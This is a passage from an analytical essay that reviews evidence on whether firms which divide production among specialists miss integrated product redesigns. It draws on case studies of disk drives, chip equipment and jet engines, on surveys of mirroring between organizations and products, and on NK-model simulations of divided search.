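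Some of what followed fits this idea. IBM, which made nearly all of its own key components, was almost three years ahead of its nearest competitor. Many other firms put off the change and tried to get more out of conventional heads. Western Digital moved late, and its chairman told shareholders in its *Annual Report and Form 10-K* (1998) that it had lost share in desktop drives "primarily because of the timing" of its move to the new heads. Its revenue fell 15% that year, and it then agreed to buy components from IBM and license IBM's designs. But the whole industry had overproduced, and every publicly owned drive maker reported losses, so late adoption explains the lost market share better than the lost revenue.

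The independent head makers' troubles are weaker evidence for the trap than they appear, because Applied Magnetics recognized the change early, worked across the interface and still failed. It already listed magnetoresistive heads among its products in a 1994 filing. Paul Frank, who ran its research, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Paul D. Frank* (2017) that it had development agreements with three drive makers at once and that customers liked its prototypes. Those agreements should also have helped his engineers learn how the head affected the rest of the drive. The difficulty came in production, which Frank blames partly on the research department's limited equipment budget.

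Applied Magnetics failed during the transition to the next generation, the giant magnetoresistive head, which IBM introduced in 1997. StorageNewsletter (2000) reported that the company's yearly sales had dropped from $184 million to $39 million and that it had lost $236 million. The newsletter attributed this to both long delays with the new heads and a slump in which drive makers wanted fewer heads at ever lower prices. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2000, according to Tech Monitor.

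Read-Rite lasted a little longer. Its sales peaked at $1.2 billion in 1996, according to StorageNewsletter (2023), and it went bankrupt in 2003. Western Digital, a drive maker that had once been late with the new heads, bought Read-Rite's head-making business from the bankruptcy trustee (Western Digital, 2003) and began to make its own heads.

Some specialists survived. In the late 1990s the three largest independent head makers were Read-Rite, Yamaha and TDK. Yamaha left the business, but TDK stayed. Hewlett-Packard had developed its own magnetoresistive head by 1994. It licensed the technology to a firm that sold heads on the open market and later became part of TDK. The new head did not fit within the old interfaces between components, but other firms could still make it and sell it separately once they had worked out the new requirements.

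The drive makers' record is mixed as well. In May 1997 the National Research Council's ranking by recording density, the amount of data a drive fits on a square inch of disk, had these firms among its top seven:

| Rank | Firm | Megabits per square inch | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM | 2,638 | Nearly all key components in-house |
| 2 | Hitachi | 2,013 | Nearly all key components in-house |
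| 3 | Quantum | 1,646 | Another company assembled all its drives |
| 5 | Fujitsu | 1,300 | Nearly all key components in-house |
| 7 | Seagate | 1,108 | Nearly all key components in-house |

Quantum's position counts against the theory, but less than it seems to, because Quantum may have been a systems integrator like ASML. Seagate had everything in-house and was well behind, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. The ranking also changed often, since the newest product usually ranked first.

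McKendrick also tracked 28 drive makers and found that the share producing at least one of four key components themselves rose from 75% in 1983 to 91% in 1991 and 94% in 1995. Most of the rise came before any of IBM's competitors sold a drive that used the new heads, so it may not have been a response to them. Twelve of the 28 firms had stopped making drives by 1995, so part of the rise may have come from the exit of small firms that bought all four components.

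There is good evidence that the new heads made the parts interdependent, but much weaker evidence that specialists failed because they were organized around separate parts. Falling prices and trouble with mass production could have ruined them anyway.

### Software in cars

Cars are an intermediate case. Langlois (1998), in *Capabilities and Vertical Disintegration in Process Technology*, uses them as an example of a closed system, because the manufacturer chooses the car's attributes and sells it as a package. A carmaker can therefore order a redesign that crosses its suppliers' boundaries, which no one could do for bicycle drivetrains. But carmakers have bought many of their electronic modules with the supplier's software already installed, while Tesla designed much of its software and electronics centrally.

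In 2023 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told the Fully Charged podcast that Ford's cars had about 150 such modules, with software from about as many companies. He said Ford had to ask a supplier's permission to change the software that controlled a seat. The next year Volkswagen agreed to invest up to $5.8 billion in the electric vehicle maker Rivian and a joint venture based on Rivian's electronics and software.

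Farley could describe the problem exactly by 2023, so Ford's obstacle then was that other companies owned the code, not that Ford failed to see the problem. We can't tell from an interview given afterward how long Ford's engineers had known this. Even a large sales gain by a company with centrally designed software would not show that the software caused it, because a carmaker's yearly results also depend on batteries, tariffs, subsidies and the age of its models.

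### A common standard for chip equipment

Langlois's main subject is the cluster tool, a chip-making machine. Chip makers traditionally processed wafers in batches, sometimes more than a hundred in one furnace. Between steps the wafers waited in ordinary clean-room air, where oxygen could damage them. A cluster tool combines several steps and passes each wafer from one chamber to the next in a controlled atmosphere, so the chip maker can skip some of the cleaning. Steps once done on separate machines, often from separate companies, now had to work together in one tool.

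Applied Materials sold cluster tools with proprietary interfaces. Other American equipment makers, many of them smaller, saw that this redesign crossed their existing boundaries and drew new ones to suit it. They agreed on common interface standards so that a chip maker could combine chambers from different companies. Bicycle part makers, by contrast, had mostly reacted to Shimano with incompatible systems of their own.

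Langlois explains why this might work using the economist David Teece's distinction between systemic and autonomous innovation. A systemic innovation requires several stages of production to change at once, which is easier if one company owns them all. An autonomous innovation changes only one stage, which suits a network of specialists. Langlois adds that an industry can partly choose which kind it gets. Once firms have agreed on a standard, a new chamber requires a change to one part rather than a new machine. Langlois therefore expected the standard to favor a loose network of small, specialized firms.

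The forecast looks too optimistic. Applied Materials had become the world's largest maker of chip equipment by 1992 and remained so for most of the next three decades. But its total sales cover many kinds of machine, so they are a poor measure of who won in cluster tools. The common standard doesn't seem to have displaced the integrated producer, but the specialists didn't disappear as the small bicycle firms had.

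Market shares in the wider industry also need to be interpreted with caution. Between 1980 and 1988, the American share of sales in three major kinds of chip equipment fell from 75% to 49%, and many experts blamed the decline on the industry having too many small, uncoordinated firms. By 1992, American equipment makers were recovering. Langlois attributes this largely to growing demand for personal computers, whose processors were an American strength, and to new chip makers in countries without their own equipment industry, such as South Korea. If the recovery came mainly from demand, neither it nor the earlier decline is good evidence of how well specialization works.

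### Where a standard stops working

A standard can only help if firms are able to write down how their parts affect each other. Ernst (2004), in *Limits to Modularity*, examined this in chip design, and interviewed people at 60 companies and 15 research institutions in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, China and Malaysia in 2002 and 2003. He borrows four conditions from Chesbrough that an industry has to meet before separate firms can coordinate through the market:

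- Knowledge of how the components interact has to spread beyond a single firm.
- Firms need a shared language in which to specify exactly what a component should do.
- They need tools to check that a component meets its specification.
- There have to be enough capable suppliers that a buyer can switch between them.

A product can have cleanly separated parts and still fail these conditions.

Chip makers had met the conditions fairly well. Shared design rules let some companies only design chips and others only manufacture them. Ernst argues that the first three conditions then weakened as circuits became much smaller and designers began to put entire systems on one chip. Firms could no longer state all the relevant interactions in a set of rules, and checking a design became much harder. By his account, verification took up 60% to 70% of hardware design time for such chips.

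This evidence is useful because it identifies a mechanism and doesn't depend on which firms won. It suggests that an interface can fail gradually as more interactions fall outside its specification, and that a rise in the effort needed for checking may be an early sign.

But the industry did not return to integrated companies. AMD, which had made its own processors, spun off its factories in 2009. Nvidia and Apple design some of the world's most advanced chips and rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to make them. The firms seem to have handled the extra coordination by working together more closely, much as ASML and Zeiss did in lithography, rather than by merging. The engineers Ernst interviewed probably exaggerated the danger somewhat, because people in the middle of a difficult transition can describe what no longer works but can't yet know what tools and arrangements the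 industry will develop in response.

### How scholars choose their cases

Fixson and Park chose bicycle drivetrains because they were unusual. Most of the research they review finds that products such as computers, web browsers and college textbooks become more modular over time. They also cite a study of machine tool controllers, in which the microprocessor led to a more integrated design for only a few years before the parts began to separate again. A study that ended during those years would have missed the reversal.

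Choosing an unusual case is a sensible way to find out how something can happen, but it gives no idea of how often it does. Suppose a fraction *p* of all integrated redesigns succeed, and that scholars write about a success with probability *a* and about a failure with probability *b*. The proportion of successes among the published cases is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If only one redesign in ten succeeds, but scholars write about 90% of the successes and 2% of the failures, successes will make up 83% of the published cases. These numbers are invented, but scholars surely write about a much larger share of successes than of failures, because historians are drawn to redesigns that transform an industry and products that nobody buys are soon forgotten. Shimano's aerodynamic parts appear only in two footnotes of Fixson and Park's paper, and might not appear at all if Shimano had not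 succeeded a few years later.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction. A divided industry may overlook a good integrated design so completely that nobody builds it. Redesigns that nobody attempted don't appear in market data, so published cases can't show how common this is.

Failed attempts could at least be counted. The repair handbook that Fixson and Park used has about 450 pages explaining which bicycle parts fit together. A researcher could use it and similar records to list every incompatible design that a company put on sale, then check how many were still on sale five years later.

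## Measurements of what engineers discuss and what firms know

Henderson and Clark argue that before a firm loses in the market, its engineers talk to each other about the links they already know between components and miss the others. Market records can show the loss, but not these conversations. Researchers can check part of this directly by listing the links in a product and asking its engineers whom they consulted.

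### Comparing links with conversations

The usual tool is the design structure matrix, a table that Donald Steward introduced in 1981. It lists a product's parts down the side and, in the same order, across the top. A mark in a cell means the part in that row depends on the part in that column. A second table lists teams instead of parts and records which team asked which other team for technical information. If each team designs one part, a researcher can compare the two tables and look for cells marked in only one of them.

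Suppose a fan company has three teams. In its new portable fan, the blade depends on the motor and the housing, and the motor depends on the blade. The blade and motor teams consult each other. The motor team also consults the housing team, as it did on an older model. The combined table looks like this:

| | Blade | Motor | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blade** | – | Link, discussed | Link, not discussed |
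| **Motor** | Link, discussed | – | No recorded link, discussed |
| **Housing** | Neither | Neither | – |

Four of the six cells match. The blade team's failure to ask about the housing is the kind of gap the theory predicts. The motor team's questions about the housing may be a waste of time, or may concern a link that nobody has recorded.

One part can depend on another without the reverse being true, so *n* parts give *n*(*n* − 1) cells to compare. Three parts give 6 cells, and 54 parts give 2,862.

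### The links in a jet engine

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) compares 2,862 such cells for the PW4098, a large commercial jet engine that Pratt & Whitney derived from an earlier model. The company divided the engine into eight systems and 54 components, and gave each component its own team. Six more teams were responsible for making the engine work as a whole.

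Experienced engineers identified the links between components, which could involve geometry, structural loads, materials, energy or information. They scored each kind of dependence from −2, for a harmful effect, to +2, for a necessary one. Sosa and colleagues added up the absolute values and called a link strong if the total was above 4. They then surveyed members of 57 of the 60 teams, asking whom they had dealt with during detailed design.

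The engineers listed 569 links, and the component teams had 423 interactions:

| | Strong link | Weak link | No recorded link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teams interacted** | 180 | 169 | 74 |
| **Teams did not interact** | 70 | 150 | 2,219 |

Teams consulted each other in 61% of the cells with a link and only 3% of those without one. Communication therefore followed the known links closely, but teams did not discuss 220 of the links, or 39%. The links and interactions agree in 90% of all cells, but this figure is less useful because most of the agreement comes from pairs of components with neither.

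The gaps were more common between the eight groups of teams than within them, partly because both links and conversations cluster inside groups. About 52% of the links that crossed a group boundary had no matching interaction. Once Sosa and colleagues allowed for the clustering, teams had covered the cross-boundary links better than expected.

The problem seemed worse between systems classed as modular, whose outside links run mostly to a few neighboring systems. Six of the eight systems were modular, and the other two, including the external parts and controls, had links throughout the engine. The difference is only tentative, because it was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.13) in the model that included every factor.

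Teams discussed 72% of strong links and 53% of weak ones. Sosa and colleagues expected teams to discuss strong links more often across group boundaries too, but found no significant evidence that they did. They warn managers that teams may be as likely to leave a critical link across a boundary undiscussed as a minor one.

This goes a little beyond their statistics. They found no significant difference in how a boundary affected strong and weak links, which leaves open whether strength still mattered across boundaries. Their estimates imply that the odds of an interaction were about 2.0 times as high for a strong link as for a weak one within a group, and about 1.5 times as high across a boundary.

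The follow-up interviews are more persuasive. Engineers confirmed that many strong links across boundaries had looked weak to them, so nobody had planned how to handle those links. This is close to what Henderson and Clark mean by an information filter.

### What an undiscussed link means

The company's own experts had listed all 569 links, so a link could go undiscussed without being hidden. Some of the links probably needed little discussion. For example, the new engine was supposed to keep much of the old one's geometry, so two teams could reasonably assume their parts would still fit together.

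Teams in the same group often learned about each other's changes indirectly, through a third team. Sosa and colleagues left the six integration teams out of the comparison because those teams dealt with almost everyone. The integration teams took part in 257 of the organization's 680 interactions, and could have passed on some of what the component teams did not discuss directly.

The 74 interactions without a recorded link are a more direct test of the theory, and they are partly evidence against it. Twenty-five were between modular systems, and many of those concerned real links that the experts had not identified. Some teams used their experience with earlier engines to look for such links before the tests. For instance, a turbine team realized that it had to meet a fan team about a test that would send high loads through the engine. Engineers inside an established structure can therefore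 discover some unlisted links by themselves.

Teams at Pratt & Whitney did not discover all the interactions between their parts. The company had a requirements document that set out what each system had to do, and teams were supposed to update it regularly. In two cases, teams relied on the document and saw no need to meet, but it omitted some of the loads that passed between their parts, and those loads caused trouble later.

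These are probably the same two failures whose costs Sosa and colleagues describe. One damaged hardware in early tests, and the company had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody found it until the first engines had entered service, when it cost substantially more to fix. Pratt & Whitney later made specific teams responsible for such links, including the loads that spread through the engine if a fan blade breaks off.

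The requirements document is the part of the study most relevant to an industry of separate suppliers, which usually depend on written specifications even more than departments do. A specification defines what each side must deliver, but it can also lead both sides to think they have nothing left to discuss.

This was one engine, and its basic architecture was not new. Sosa and colleagues claim only an association between links and interactions. To test Henderson and Clark's theory properly, researchers would have to build both tables before and after a change of architecture and see whether engineers' discussions still followed the old links between components.

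### Gaps and warranty repairs

Two expensive failures don't establish that communication gaps usually harm a product. *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2010) looked for a more general relationship between such gaps and product quality at a major carmaker, measuring quality by warranty repairs.

The researchers used engineering change orders, which document nearly every step in the design of a part, to work out which engineers dealt with each system and how often they communicated. According to an account in Reliable Plant, they could not rely on a survey because they needed vehicles that had been on sale for at least a year. Some of the design work was therefore five years old, and many of the engineers had moved on. The company also refused to let the researchers study e-mail and telephone records.

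They called the gap between a system's connections and its engineers' communication a "coordination deficit". Systems with larger deficits tended to need more warranty repairs. The repairs came years after the design work, so they can't have caused the deficits. But the correlation alone can't rule out that rushed or understaffed projects produced both poor communication and poor parts.

Systems with a middling number of connections had more defects than either the most or the least connected ones. Wallace Hopp's explanation is that everyone expects the complex systems to be difficult and gives them plenty of attention, while the simple ones need little coordination and engineers tend to overlook the ones in between. This resembles Henderson and Clark's argument that a modest change can be harder to notice than a radical one, although the systems here differ in complexity, not in how much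 their architecture changed.

Hopp also told Reliable Plant that inadequate communication accounted for roughly 20% of design problems. Managers in the industry had told him that design caused about 40% of quality problems, so communication would account for about 8% of the total. This rough estimate suggests that communication gaps mattered but were not the main source of defects. It also concerns faults in cars the company built, and a firm could have few such faults and still miss a better architecture.

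### How common mirroring is

The largest collection of evidence is Colfer and Baldwin's review, *The mirroring hypothesis*. Of its 142 studies, 68 examined whether an organization's ties matched the links in its product or process. These ties could be communication, a shared location or a common employer. The results varied with the kind of organization:

| Subject of the studies | Matched | Partly matched | Did not match |
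|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Single firms | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| How firms manage knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open collaborative projects | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Mirroring was about as common between buyers and suppliers as within firms. It was less common in studies of knowledge, because firms often knew about technologies outside their own tasks. It was also uncommon in open collaborative projects, most of which developed software. In some of these projects, temporary groups worked closely together, and in others the core developers contributed to many modules. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools allowed people to coordinate without the usual organizational ties.

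An organization's structure can come to match its product's in two ways. James Thompson argued in 1967 that organizations should group people whose work is interdependent, which would make the organization's structure follow the product's. Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that two parts can work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface, so a design will copy its designers' communication links. Henderson and Clark's theory depends on a more specific claim, that the organization keeps its old structure after the best design has changed. A match observed at a single point in time is consistent with all three accounts.

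The seven industry studies follow changes over time, and in each one a more modular architecture appeared before the industry broke up into more specialized firms. Integrated redesigns were rarer in the review, and only two industries moved toward consolidation: bicycle drivetrains and British construction, where specialist firms merged because they could not otherwise resolve how their work fitted together. However, the studies are not a random sample.

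An organization's structure does not fully determine what it can design, either. Colfer and Baldwin describe four cases, including Black & Decker's power tools and Netscape's reorganization of its browser code, in which a close-knit team inside one firm deliberately built a product that was more modular than the firm itself. In all four, managers and engineers had seen the advantage of the new architecture and made it a priority. The cases show that a firm can work against its own structure once it has recognized the need, though Henderson and Clark consider that recognition the hardest step.

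### When mirroring becomes a trap

The other 74 studies in the review examined performance. In studies of firms and industries, mirrored organizations did well in 21 cases and badly in 6. Five of the six failures are examples of what Colfer and Baldwin call the mirroring trap, in which organizations fitted to the current architecture can't respond to a new one.

One of the five is the 1990 aligner study itself, so the review adds only four cases that support the theory. In one of these, engineers relied on working relationships from an earlier architecture, and the resulting design flaws grounded two aircraft fleets. Two others concern the chemical, steel and pharmaceutical industries, where old ways of communicating and solving problems kept companies from seeing innovations that cut across departments.

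The remaining case is the closest to an industry of separate suppliers. Sheffer and Levitt found that the fragmented American construction industry could not adopt improvements that required several specialist firms to change together. This is a failure to carry out a redesign, and we can't tell from it whether the specialists had also failed to see the redesign. A builder may know what would make a better wall but have no way to get the electrician, the plumber and the window supplier to change their work at the same time.

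In ten other cases, firms made almost the opposite mistake. They divided up the work before they understood how the parts affected each other, then had to deal with unexpected links as they appeared. From the 1990s, Ford tried to hand the design and testing of whole car modules to suppliers. It moved quickly and failed, while Hyundai went more slowly and seemed to be succeeding.

Colfer and Baldwin recommend partial mirroring for industries whose technology changes quickly. In partial mirroring, a firm divides the work along the product's boundaries but keeps knowledge that extends beyond its own share. They found 20 cases among firms, all of them successful, but they treat this result with caution because management scholars like to study successful companies.

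### Knowing more than a firm makes

Partial mirroring is also the main reply to the claim that divided production keeps firms from noticing changes in the whole system. A company can buy a component and still employ people who understand it. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) developed this argument in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* from the history of aircraft engine controls, which regulate things such as fuel flow.

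They give two reasons why an engine maker needs to know more than its own production requires. First, the technologies in an engine develop at different speeds. If electronic controls improve faster than turbines, someone has to work out how the turbine should change to take advantage of the better controls. Second, nobody can fully predict how the parts will affect each other in the finished product. A firm with this wider knowledge can act as a systems integrator, coordinating specialized suppliers without owning them, as ASML did in lithography.

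Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital*, disputes part of the history. According to Mukai, Brusoni and colleagues argued that ties between engine makers and control suppliers loosened after digital controls arrived in the early 1980s, because the two technologies had begun to develop more evenly or interact more predictably. Mukai finds that engines and controls kept advancing in turn. Engines improved greatly in the 1960s and 1970s, when electronic controls were already being introduced gradually. Engines changed little in the 1980s, while controls advanced rapidly, and improved again in the 1990s.

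If Mukai is right, something else loosened the ties. But his objection does little to weaken the case for broad knowledge and may even strengthen it, because a firm whose technologies advance in turn has to keep adjusting them to each other.

Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner tried to measure how much this knowledge is worth, which a history of engine controls can't do. Their paper *What Firms Make vs. What They Know* (2012) followed 36 makers of dynamic random-access memory, the standard working memory in computers, through 12 generations of chips from 1974 to 2005. These firms were customers of the lithography machine makers that Kapoor and Adner also studied.

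Each generation of memory chips required smaller circuits, so a manufacturer had to get new masks, resists and aligners to work together in its own factory. Some firms made their own masks, but none made resist and only Hitachi made aligners. Kapoor and Adner measured what each firm knew about masks and resists by counting the relevant patents it had applied for in the three years before it launched a new chip. They measured performance by counting how many quarters after the industry's first launch the firm launched its own chip.

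They also had to decide which generations were architectural. They listed the changes in the printing process behind each generation, showed the list to industry experts and revised it until everyone agreed. The 64-kilobit chip, for example, involved a move from proximity to projection printing, which changed how the aligner and the mask worked together. The one-megabit chip needed only better components.

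Firms that made their own masks were generally faster, and their lead was larger when the architecture changed. A 2009 version of the paper estimates how many quarters an average firm that bought its masks trailed one that made them:

| Buyer's knowledge of masks and resists | Component change | Architectural change |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| One standard deviation higher | 1.0 | 2.7 |

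These delays were expensive. In the first two years of the 64-megabit generation, the market was worth an average of $497 million a quarter.

The first row supports the idea that divided production is a greater disadvantage when the links between components change. The second suggests that knowledge can make up for much of this disadvantage but not all of it, since a well-informed buyer still trailed by more than half a year after an architectural change.

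In the table, knowledge shortens the delay by 2.3 quarters for architectural changes and 1.5 for other changes. The reduction is larger for architectural changes because their delay is longer and, under the model's assumption, a given amount of knowledge shortens a buyer's delay by the same percentage in both cases. The difference is therefore not evidence that knowledge is especially useful for architectural changes. Kapoor and Adner did not test whether knowing about a component helps a firm discover new links.

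Firms also chose whether to make masks, and larger firms were more likely to make them. Kapoor and Adner corrected for this choice using the number of independent mask suppliers, which they assumed affected a firm's decision to buy masks but not how quickly it launched its chips. Their results held when they allowed for lasting differences between firms. Neither method rules out every alternative explanation. For example, a firm that had recently hired better engineers might have patented more and launched sooner, even if the patents themselves made no difference.

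Another finding fits Henderson and Clark's theory less well. Although architectural change slowed some incumbents, an established memory maker was first to market in all 12 generations, including the architectural ones. This may be because the changes affected how firms printed the chips, and a newcomer would still have had to learn how to design and mass-produce memory.

The interviews help explain how knowledge of a purchased component could help a firm move faster. A manager at a firm that bought its masks and resists said this expertise helped in choosing suppliers but was more useful for writing contracts and judging each new version a supplier sent. Kapoor and Adner also cite research on Toyota, which invested in learning about electronics while it was still buying parts from Denso. Toyota's engineers said their discussions with Denso improved, because Toyota's staff had sometimes asked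 naive questions before.

Knowing about resist, which all of the firms bought, measurably helped only those that also bought their masks. An industry expert suggested that firms that depended on suppliers for most of their technology had more reason to learn to work well with them.

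## Simulations and laboratory experiments on divided search

An industry that misses a better design usually leaves no record of it. In a simulation, researchers choose how the parts affect each other, so they can work out the best design in advance and check whether separate searchers find it. They can also leave out patents, exchange rates and other factors that complicate the field evidence. But simulated firms fail only for reasons the researchers built in.

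### Two owners and a better fan

Suppose one company makes the blade of a fan and another makes the motor. Each has an old and a new version of its part, and the value of the fan depends on the combination:

| | Old motor | New motor |
|---|---|---|
| **Old blade** | 6 | 5 |
| **New blade** | 4 | 9 |

The fan starts with both old parts and a value of 6. The blade company tries its new blade, finds that the value drops to 4, and rejects it. The motor company tries its new motor, finds that the value drops to 5, and rejects it too. Both tests are accurate, and both companies want the best possible fan. Yet the fan stays at 6, even though the two new parts together would raise its value to 9.

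The new blade alone lowers the fan's value by 2, and the new motor alone lowers it by 1. If these effects added up, a fan with both new parts would be worth 3. It is worth 9, and the difference of 6 measures how much the value of one change depends on the other.

When that difference is zero, dividing the work loses nothing. Suppose the new blade always adds 2 and the new motor always adds 1. Each company would then adopt its new part without consulting the other, and the fan would reach 9 whichever company moved first.

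The companies in the first case could find the better fan by testing both new parts together, which takes only one more test. With more parts, testing combinations of changes soon takes much longer. Ten parts with two versions each allow 10 single changes, 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,024 configurations in all. If each test takes a week, the single changes take ten weeks, the pairs take most of a year, and a full search takes almost 20 years. Faster testing, including automated search by AI, would help, but every extra part still doubles the number of configurations.

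Knowing the links helps much more. If engineers know that the ten parts form five independent pairs, they can find the best design with three tests per pair, or 15 in total. The tests they avoid are the value of architectural knowledge in this example. Engineers who have paired the parts wrongly will also finish after 15 tests, and may not realize that they missed anything.

### The NK model

Most simulations of this problem build on the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. A design has *N* parts, each in version 0 or version 1. The contribution of each part depends on its own version and on the versions of *K* other parts, so it can face 2<sup>*K*+1</sup> different situations. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each situation. The value of the whole design is the average contribution:

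*V* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*<sub>*N*</sub>)/*N*.

If *K* is zero, the parts are independent, and someone who changes one part at a time and keeps every improvement will always reach the best design. As *K* rises, there are more local peaks, which are designs that no single change can improve, like the fan with both old parts.

When *K* is at its maximum, *N* − 1, changing any part gives every part a new random contribution. A design then has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of beating all *N* of its neighbors, which would make it a local peak. A ten-part product would have about 93 local peaks (1,024/11), only one of which is the best design.

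Kauffman's version places the links at random. Engineers usually try to group strongly linked parts, so management researchers have adapted the model to products whose links form clusters.

### Teams that judge only their own work

In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) simulated firms that each had to make 30 design choices. The choices formed five true modules of six choices each, with strong links inside each module and a few weak links between modules. The firms did not know this structure, and they divided the choices equally among anywhere from one to 30 teams.

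In each period, every team picked one of its choices at random and worked out how switching it would affect the average performance of the team's own module. It switched if that average would rise, and ignored any effect on other teams. These were the results after 100 periods, averaged over 100 runs:

| Number of teams | Average value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 |
| 5 (the true division) | 0.680 |
| 30 | Between 0.565 and 0.575 |

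A design chosen at random has an expected value of 0.5, so the firms with 30 teams had gained little. They stopped improving after about ten periods, but each firm's performance kept rising and falling as one team's improvements spoiled another's. This can happen with only two teams. If the blade team scores best when both parts are the same age, and the motor team scores best when their ages differ, one team will always want to change its part.

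The firm with a single team improved slowly because it tried only one change per period, but it kept improving and had reached 0.685 by period 1,000. Firms with three or six teams did about as well as those with five, so a small mistake in dividing the work hardly mattered.

Ethiraj and Levinthal compare the firms that had too many teams with a newspaper account of Intel's Itanium processor. As many as 500 people worked on the chip, in separate groups that did not know exactly how their modules would fit together. When the project leader first combined the modules in mid-1996, the chip was far too large to manufacture economically. Engineers later sped up signals in some modules, and many of these changes disrupted other modules, whose engineers had to rework their designs. The case illustrates the mechanism well, but Ethiraj and Levinthal chose it because it fits.

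They conclude that a designer who doesn't know the true modules should make too few rather than too many. This is convincing for extreme cases but less so for small mistakes. In a later experiment, each module too many lowered a firm's performance by 0.0075, and each module too few lowered it by 0.0059. They report that this gap is statistically significant, but they divided it by the difference between the two standard errors. That difference is always smaller than the standard error of the gap, so the test exaggerates the significance. Firms also had much more room to err by having too many modules (up to 25) than by having too few (at most four).

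That later experiment also let each of ten firms working on the same problem replace one of its modules with a better-performing version from another firm. With copying, firms with the right five modules reached 0.718. Firms with 15 or 30 modules still barely improved, because their teams kept altering the modules that other firms wanted to copy.

When firms could only copy, too many modules worked better than too few, because a firm that copies a large module gets its bad choices along with the good ones. This advantage of a finely divided industry depends on buyers being able to judge each part separately. Ethiraj and Levinthal think buyers can do this for the parts of a personal computer, where processors and disk drives have separate markets, but not for the parts of an operating system like Windows.

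### Teams that judge the whole product

Teams can get stuck even when they judge every change by its effect on the whole product, as the two fan companies did. Marengo and Dosi analyze this kind of failure in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*. In their model, each team or firm controls a block of parts. It can change several parts in its block at once, but a change is kept only if it doesn't make the whole product worse.

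They give an example with three parts, in which the digits show the version of each part in order:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | 100 | 010 | 110 | 011 | 001 | 000 | 111 | 101 |

Suppose three separate owners start with 001. The only single change that improves the product leads to 011, and the only single change that improves it further leads to 010, the second-best design. To get from there to 100, the owners of the first two parts would have to change them together. If only one owner makes a change, the product falls to third or sixth place.

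A single company that controlled both of those parts could make the move, and could then reach the best design from any starting point. But a merged company that controlled the first and third parts, or the second and third, would still be stuck at 010. The outcome therefore depends on which parts each company controls as well as how many companies there are.

Marengo and Dosi also prove that some products can't be divided at all without this risk. If the second-best design differs from the best one in every part, only a complete redesign can improve on it. The fan is the smallest possible example, since its second-best design uses all old parts and its best uses all new ones.

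Competition does not solve the problem, because customers can choose only among products that somebody has made. A better division of the work would solve it, but Marengo and Dosi argue that finding the right division is harder than finding the best product. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that an industry of competent specialists could miss an integrated design indefinitely, although separate owners can still reach the best design from a lucky starting point.

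In random NK problems with 12 parts, even a few links per part usually made it unsafe to divide the product. But those links were scattered at random, which is a harsh assumption for a product that engineers designed. A firm that would accept any of the best few percent of designs could use considerably smaller blocks, and each part removed from the largest block halved the expected search time.

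### Speed against final quality

Marengo and Dosi also compared two ways of searching a 12-part product that could not safely be divided. One changed a single part at a time, and the other could change any number of parts at once. The single-part search was ahead for the first 180 tests but soon got stuck. The undivided search found the best design somewhere between test 3,000 and test 3,800, but 12 parts have only 4,096 configurations, so it had made almost as many tests as there were designs.

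Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004), in *The Value and Costs of Modularity*, which a journal published in revised form in 2007, ran a larger contest. Their product had 40 parts in independent groups of five. Three populations of 100 searchers started from the same design and made 10,000 tests each, enough to cover only about one in 100 million of the possible designs. They differed in the size of their blocks:

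| Parts in each block | Early in the search | After 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well ahead | Stuck at various local peaks |
| 5 (the true division) | Behind | Every searcher had found the best design |
| 10 | Behind | Still improving slowly, but none had found the best design |

Brusoni and colleagues then added competition by replacing the 20 worst searchers after every 50 tests with new ones that used the same block size as the most successful searchers. The single-part searchers took over the population, although they were the least able to find the best design. They conclude that strong competition can favor firms that divide their work too finely, because those firms improve quickly at first.

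If this happens in real industries, a finely divided industry may reflect intense short-term competition rather than a good way to search. But the result depends on how the newcomers started. Each began with a random design and so repeated the early phase, when single-part search does best. A real entrant can usually start by studying a good existing product. Less frequent selection would presumably also have given the searchers with blocks of five time to pull ahead.

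In their simulations, a search that changed many parts at once recovered better after a severe shock, even if the parts didn't affect each other. They therefore also challenge the common view that modular designs are best in unstable markets. A shock can leave a firm with a product much worse than average, so even a random replacement will probably be a large improvement. By contrast, changing one part out of 1,000 can raise the average score of the parts by at most 0.001.

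This arithmetic is correct, but it is weak evidence about real redesigns. Brusoni and colleagues measured only the first attempt after each shock, not how far the firms had progressed by the next one. Their integrated search also changes parts blindly, whereas a real company redesigning its product has some idea of what it wants. Marengo and Dosi simulated longer competition under repeated shocks and found that undivided organizations took over as the shocks became more frequent.

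The simulated shocks changed how good each design was, but not the pattern of links. Henderson and Clark were concerned with firms that keep their old division of work when the links change. The simulations show that a wrong division hurts performance, but not how a firm comes to have one or how long it keeps it.

### Changing several parts at once

The teams in Ethiraj and Levinthal's model judged changes by the effect on their own module and could change only one thing at a time. The searchers in Brusoni and colleagues' model had neither limit, as long as they controlled more than one part. Fang and Kim (2018), in *The power and limits of modularity*, replicated both kinds of search to find out which difference mattered.

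They attribute a significant part of the second method's advantage to changing several parts at once. They also found that this ability has to be combined with judging the whole product. In the fan example, the two makers judged every change by the value of the whole fan, but each could change only its own part, so they stayed at 6. The second method also did better on products without a modular structure, though *The power and limits of modularity* reports a smaller advantage there.

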